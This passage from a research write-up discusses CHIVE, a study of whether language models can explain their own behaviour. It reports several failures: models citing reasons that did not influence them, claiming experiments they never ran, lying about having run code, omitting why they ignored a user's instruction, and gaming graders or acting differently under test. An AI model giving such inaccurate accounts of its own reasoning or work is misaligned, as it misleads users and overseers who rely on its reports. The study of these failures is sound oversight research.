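A yes/no prediction helps only someone who already suspects a cause. A model that could name the cause when asked why would be more useful, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained both models to write the investigators' full explanations. The explanations describe the behaviour, its causes, the edits that support them and the hypotheses that failed.

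For the hint tests, a judge checked whether the explanation cited the hint as an influence only when it had mattered, and always when it had. Training raised Qwen3.5-397B from 59% to 68% correct, slightly above the 64% for Opus, but didn't improve Qwen3-8B. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost never mentioned the user's opinion. Afterwards, it cited the opinion as an influence in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% of those where it hadn't. Most hint tests score only the influenced cases, so this change would have looked like a large improvement on them.

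Opus did no better with the users' opinions when asked an open question. It named the opinion as a reason every time, whether or not the opinion had changed its answer. It had distinguished the same kinds of cases much better when asked directly whether removing the opinion would change the answer. Opus may have always given this reason because a user's opinion is an obvious and plausible explanation for a verdict that agrees with it.

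The researchers then gave explanations of behaviours from new conversations to five predictors, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8. Explanations from the trained models helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. These explanations confidently named specific edits that often wouldn't have had the stated effect. A strong predictor may follow such an explanation over its own better judgement, but a weak one understands less of the conversation by itself, so following the explanation is less likely to make its prediction worse.

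The format of the training examples may have contributed. The example for randomNum is written in the first person and gives an error rate of about 57% with one pair of names and 20% with another. The investigator measured those rates, but a model answering a user's question has run no experiments and has to guess both the edits and their effects. Training on such reports could easily teach the model to sound as if it had tested its explanation.

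When the investigation found a single clear trigger, such as a particular phrase, the trained models also named it more often than the untrained ones did. But the same system produced both the training data and the test, so the researchers consider this only preliminary evidence.

### Whether a model has privileged access to its own causes

A model trained to predict its own behaviour could learn its habits from the training examples, as any other model could, or it could have privileged access to its internal state. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers train a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model predicts itself better than the second does, the examples alone can't explain the difference.

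Karvonen and colleagues ran this test in both directions with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained both models on 23,944 claims about Qwen, tested them on new claims about Qwen, and then repeated the procedure with claims about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

This seems to conflict with Mayne and colleagues' finding that a model's own explanations help predictors more than another model's do, but the other models in that experiment had never been trained on examples of the behavior of the model they stood in for. If the advantage comes from stable habits, such as Claude Sonnet's emphasis on low pay, it should appear in that experiment and disappear once the other model has been trained on thousands of examples of those habits.

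The advantage that Mayne and colleagues found was at most about one percentage point of accuracy. With the roughly 1,500 test claims about Qwen, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 1.1 points, so an advantage that small could easily go unnoticed. The tasks also differed, since a description with about ten listed features contains far fewer possible causes than a long conversation does.

Other training experiments have given mixed results. Zeng and colleagues asked models to estimate how likely an edit was to change an answer. After training, a Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama itself did, but with Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, each model was better at predicting itself.

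*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports a clear advantage on another task, describing what a model's internal features represent. With under 1% of the training data, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on its own features, while Qwen3-8B reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower. The same researchers found an advantage with hints for the pair of models that CHIVE used. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that varied conversations may need more data, because both models must learn the target's general habits before any inside information can help. That is possible, though the advantage in the internal features experiment was greatest with little data.

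*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, which used CHIVE for part of its training data, reports the largest advantage. It gave Qwen3.6-27B an extra role, the observer, that answers questions about what the model has done. On tests for problems such as flattery and false claims, the observer averaged an AUC of 0.907. Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen reached 0.684 and 0.647.

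However, access to Qwen's internal state can't explain all of that difference. One test is to detect whether the model lied, for example by claiming to have run code when it had not. The conversation alone is often enough to tell, and an outside model without the special training had an AUC of 0.995. The two larger models had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.63 after training. Their low scores seem to have another cause, perhaps that the training or the answer format didn't suit them, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of being the same model.

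### Reasoning traces in real conversations

In CHIVE's main experiments, the models answered without visible reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could, because some of their models don't have it. The results above concern post-hoc explanations of free-text answers and don't show whether an explanation drawn from a reasoning trace would have done better.

In an appendix to the paper, the researchers repeated the whole procedure on the same WildChat prompts with reasoning switched on in Qwen3-8B and the trace limited to 1,024 tokens. The tools that read activations still didn't help, including on the 933 claims the predictor had been unsure about after reading the transcript.

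The predictor did better in this run, with an AUC of 0.87 from the transcript alone, compared with 0.81 in the run without reasoning. The researchers think the traces plausibly helped. But the two runs produced different behaviours and different claims, so the second set of claims may have been easier. Repeating the test on the same claims with the traces hidden from the predictor would show how much the traces helped.

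The appendix gives two examples of what the traces left out or got wrong. In the first, the user lists 14 television shows and asks for a short story based on any two. The model always picks *Phineas and Ferb* as one of them, and the trace gives the reason as "Phineas and Ferb was a big hit, so that's a good one". The show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, even though its popularity had not changed.

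An explanation based on this trace would cite the show's popularity, and a reader would wrongly expect the model to make the same choice if the list were reordered. The stated reason may still be partly true. The model might consider the shows in order and accept the first one that seems good enough, so popularity would matter only for a show near the top. Putting an obscure show first would test this. If the model chose that show just as often, popularity would have had little to do with the choice.

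In the second example, the user wants a timeline of an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson is "the world's first fascist dictator". In 29 of 30 responses, the model instead describes a Wilson who seeks peace, much like the real one. The traces contain plans for the timeline's wars and alliances, but 27 of the 30 include nothing about how to portray Wilson. The other three describe him as neutral, without any mention that the user said the opposite. When the investigator replaced his name with a fictional one, the peace-seeking leader appeared in only 3 of 30 responses.

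The name evidently led the model to draw on what it knew about the real Wilson, and this outweighed the user's instruction. Most of the traces omit the decision a user would most want explained, rather than giving a false reason for it. If the user asked why the model had ignored the instruction, an explanation drawn from the trace could describe the geopolitics accurately and still not answer the question. The model would have to supply a reason from outside the trace, and nothing in the trace would constrain that reason.

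These two cases show that traces in ordinary conversations can misstate or omit an important cause even when no one has planted a hint, but they don't show how often this happens. The researchers present them as qualitative examples and leave a systematic study to future work. The 27 of 30 traces that don't discuss Wilson's portrayal all come from the same prompt, so they show only that the omission is consistent for that prompt.

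The existing data would allow a first count of how often the trace omits the cause of a behaviour. The run with reasoning produced roughly 1,400 filtered claims, and a judge could check whether the trace mentions the cause behind each true one. The researchers have also released investigations of Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning, which they haven't analysed. But the resulting omission rate would apply only to surprising behaviours with a clear trigger. It could well be higher than the rate for ordinary replies, because the screener may find a behaviour less surprising when the trace openly accounts for it. Both examples also come from a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

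### Causes without a clean test

CHIVE covers only behaviours that a describable edit can largely switch on or off. Suppose a model advises cutting the opening of a cover letter in 50% of its replies without the friend's remark and in 75% with it. The remark would matter for understanding the advice, but a shift of 25 points falls between the cutoffs for false and true claims. Advice that depends on several small influences is left out for the same reason. Rare behaviours are also under-represented, since an edit that completely removes a behaviour found in 40% of responses shifts the rate by only 40 points.

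Many of the behaviours are also fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. In their blog post, Karvonen and colleagues contrast them with the cases that most concern developers, such as a model that writes code to fool the program grading its work. They suggest that activation tools might do better on those cases because the model may represent more elaborate behaviours more distinctly, but the results so far give no evidence of this.

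Anyone who can run the edit doesn't need a prediction of its effect. The researchers acknowledge this and defend the test as a stand-in for cases that nobody can check. Every method that gets its correct answers from experiments on the prompt, including hint tests, has this limitation.

An explanation could still help by suggesting which of the many possible edits to a long conversation to test, but good suggestions may already be easy to get. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an activation tool had pointed to the cause of a strange behaviour, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description alone. For every case, both models named the cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, though the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, the harder task seems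 to be identifying the real cause among several plausible ones, and the models' own explanations did not reliably help with that.

For a single disputed reply, running the edits, which costs a dollar or two, is probably better than asking the model. That doesn't work when no edit isolates the suspected cause. For example, an investigator may want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test, but rewriting the prompt to look less like a test would usually change much else about the situation.
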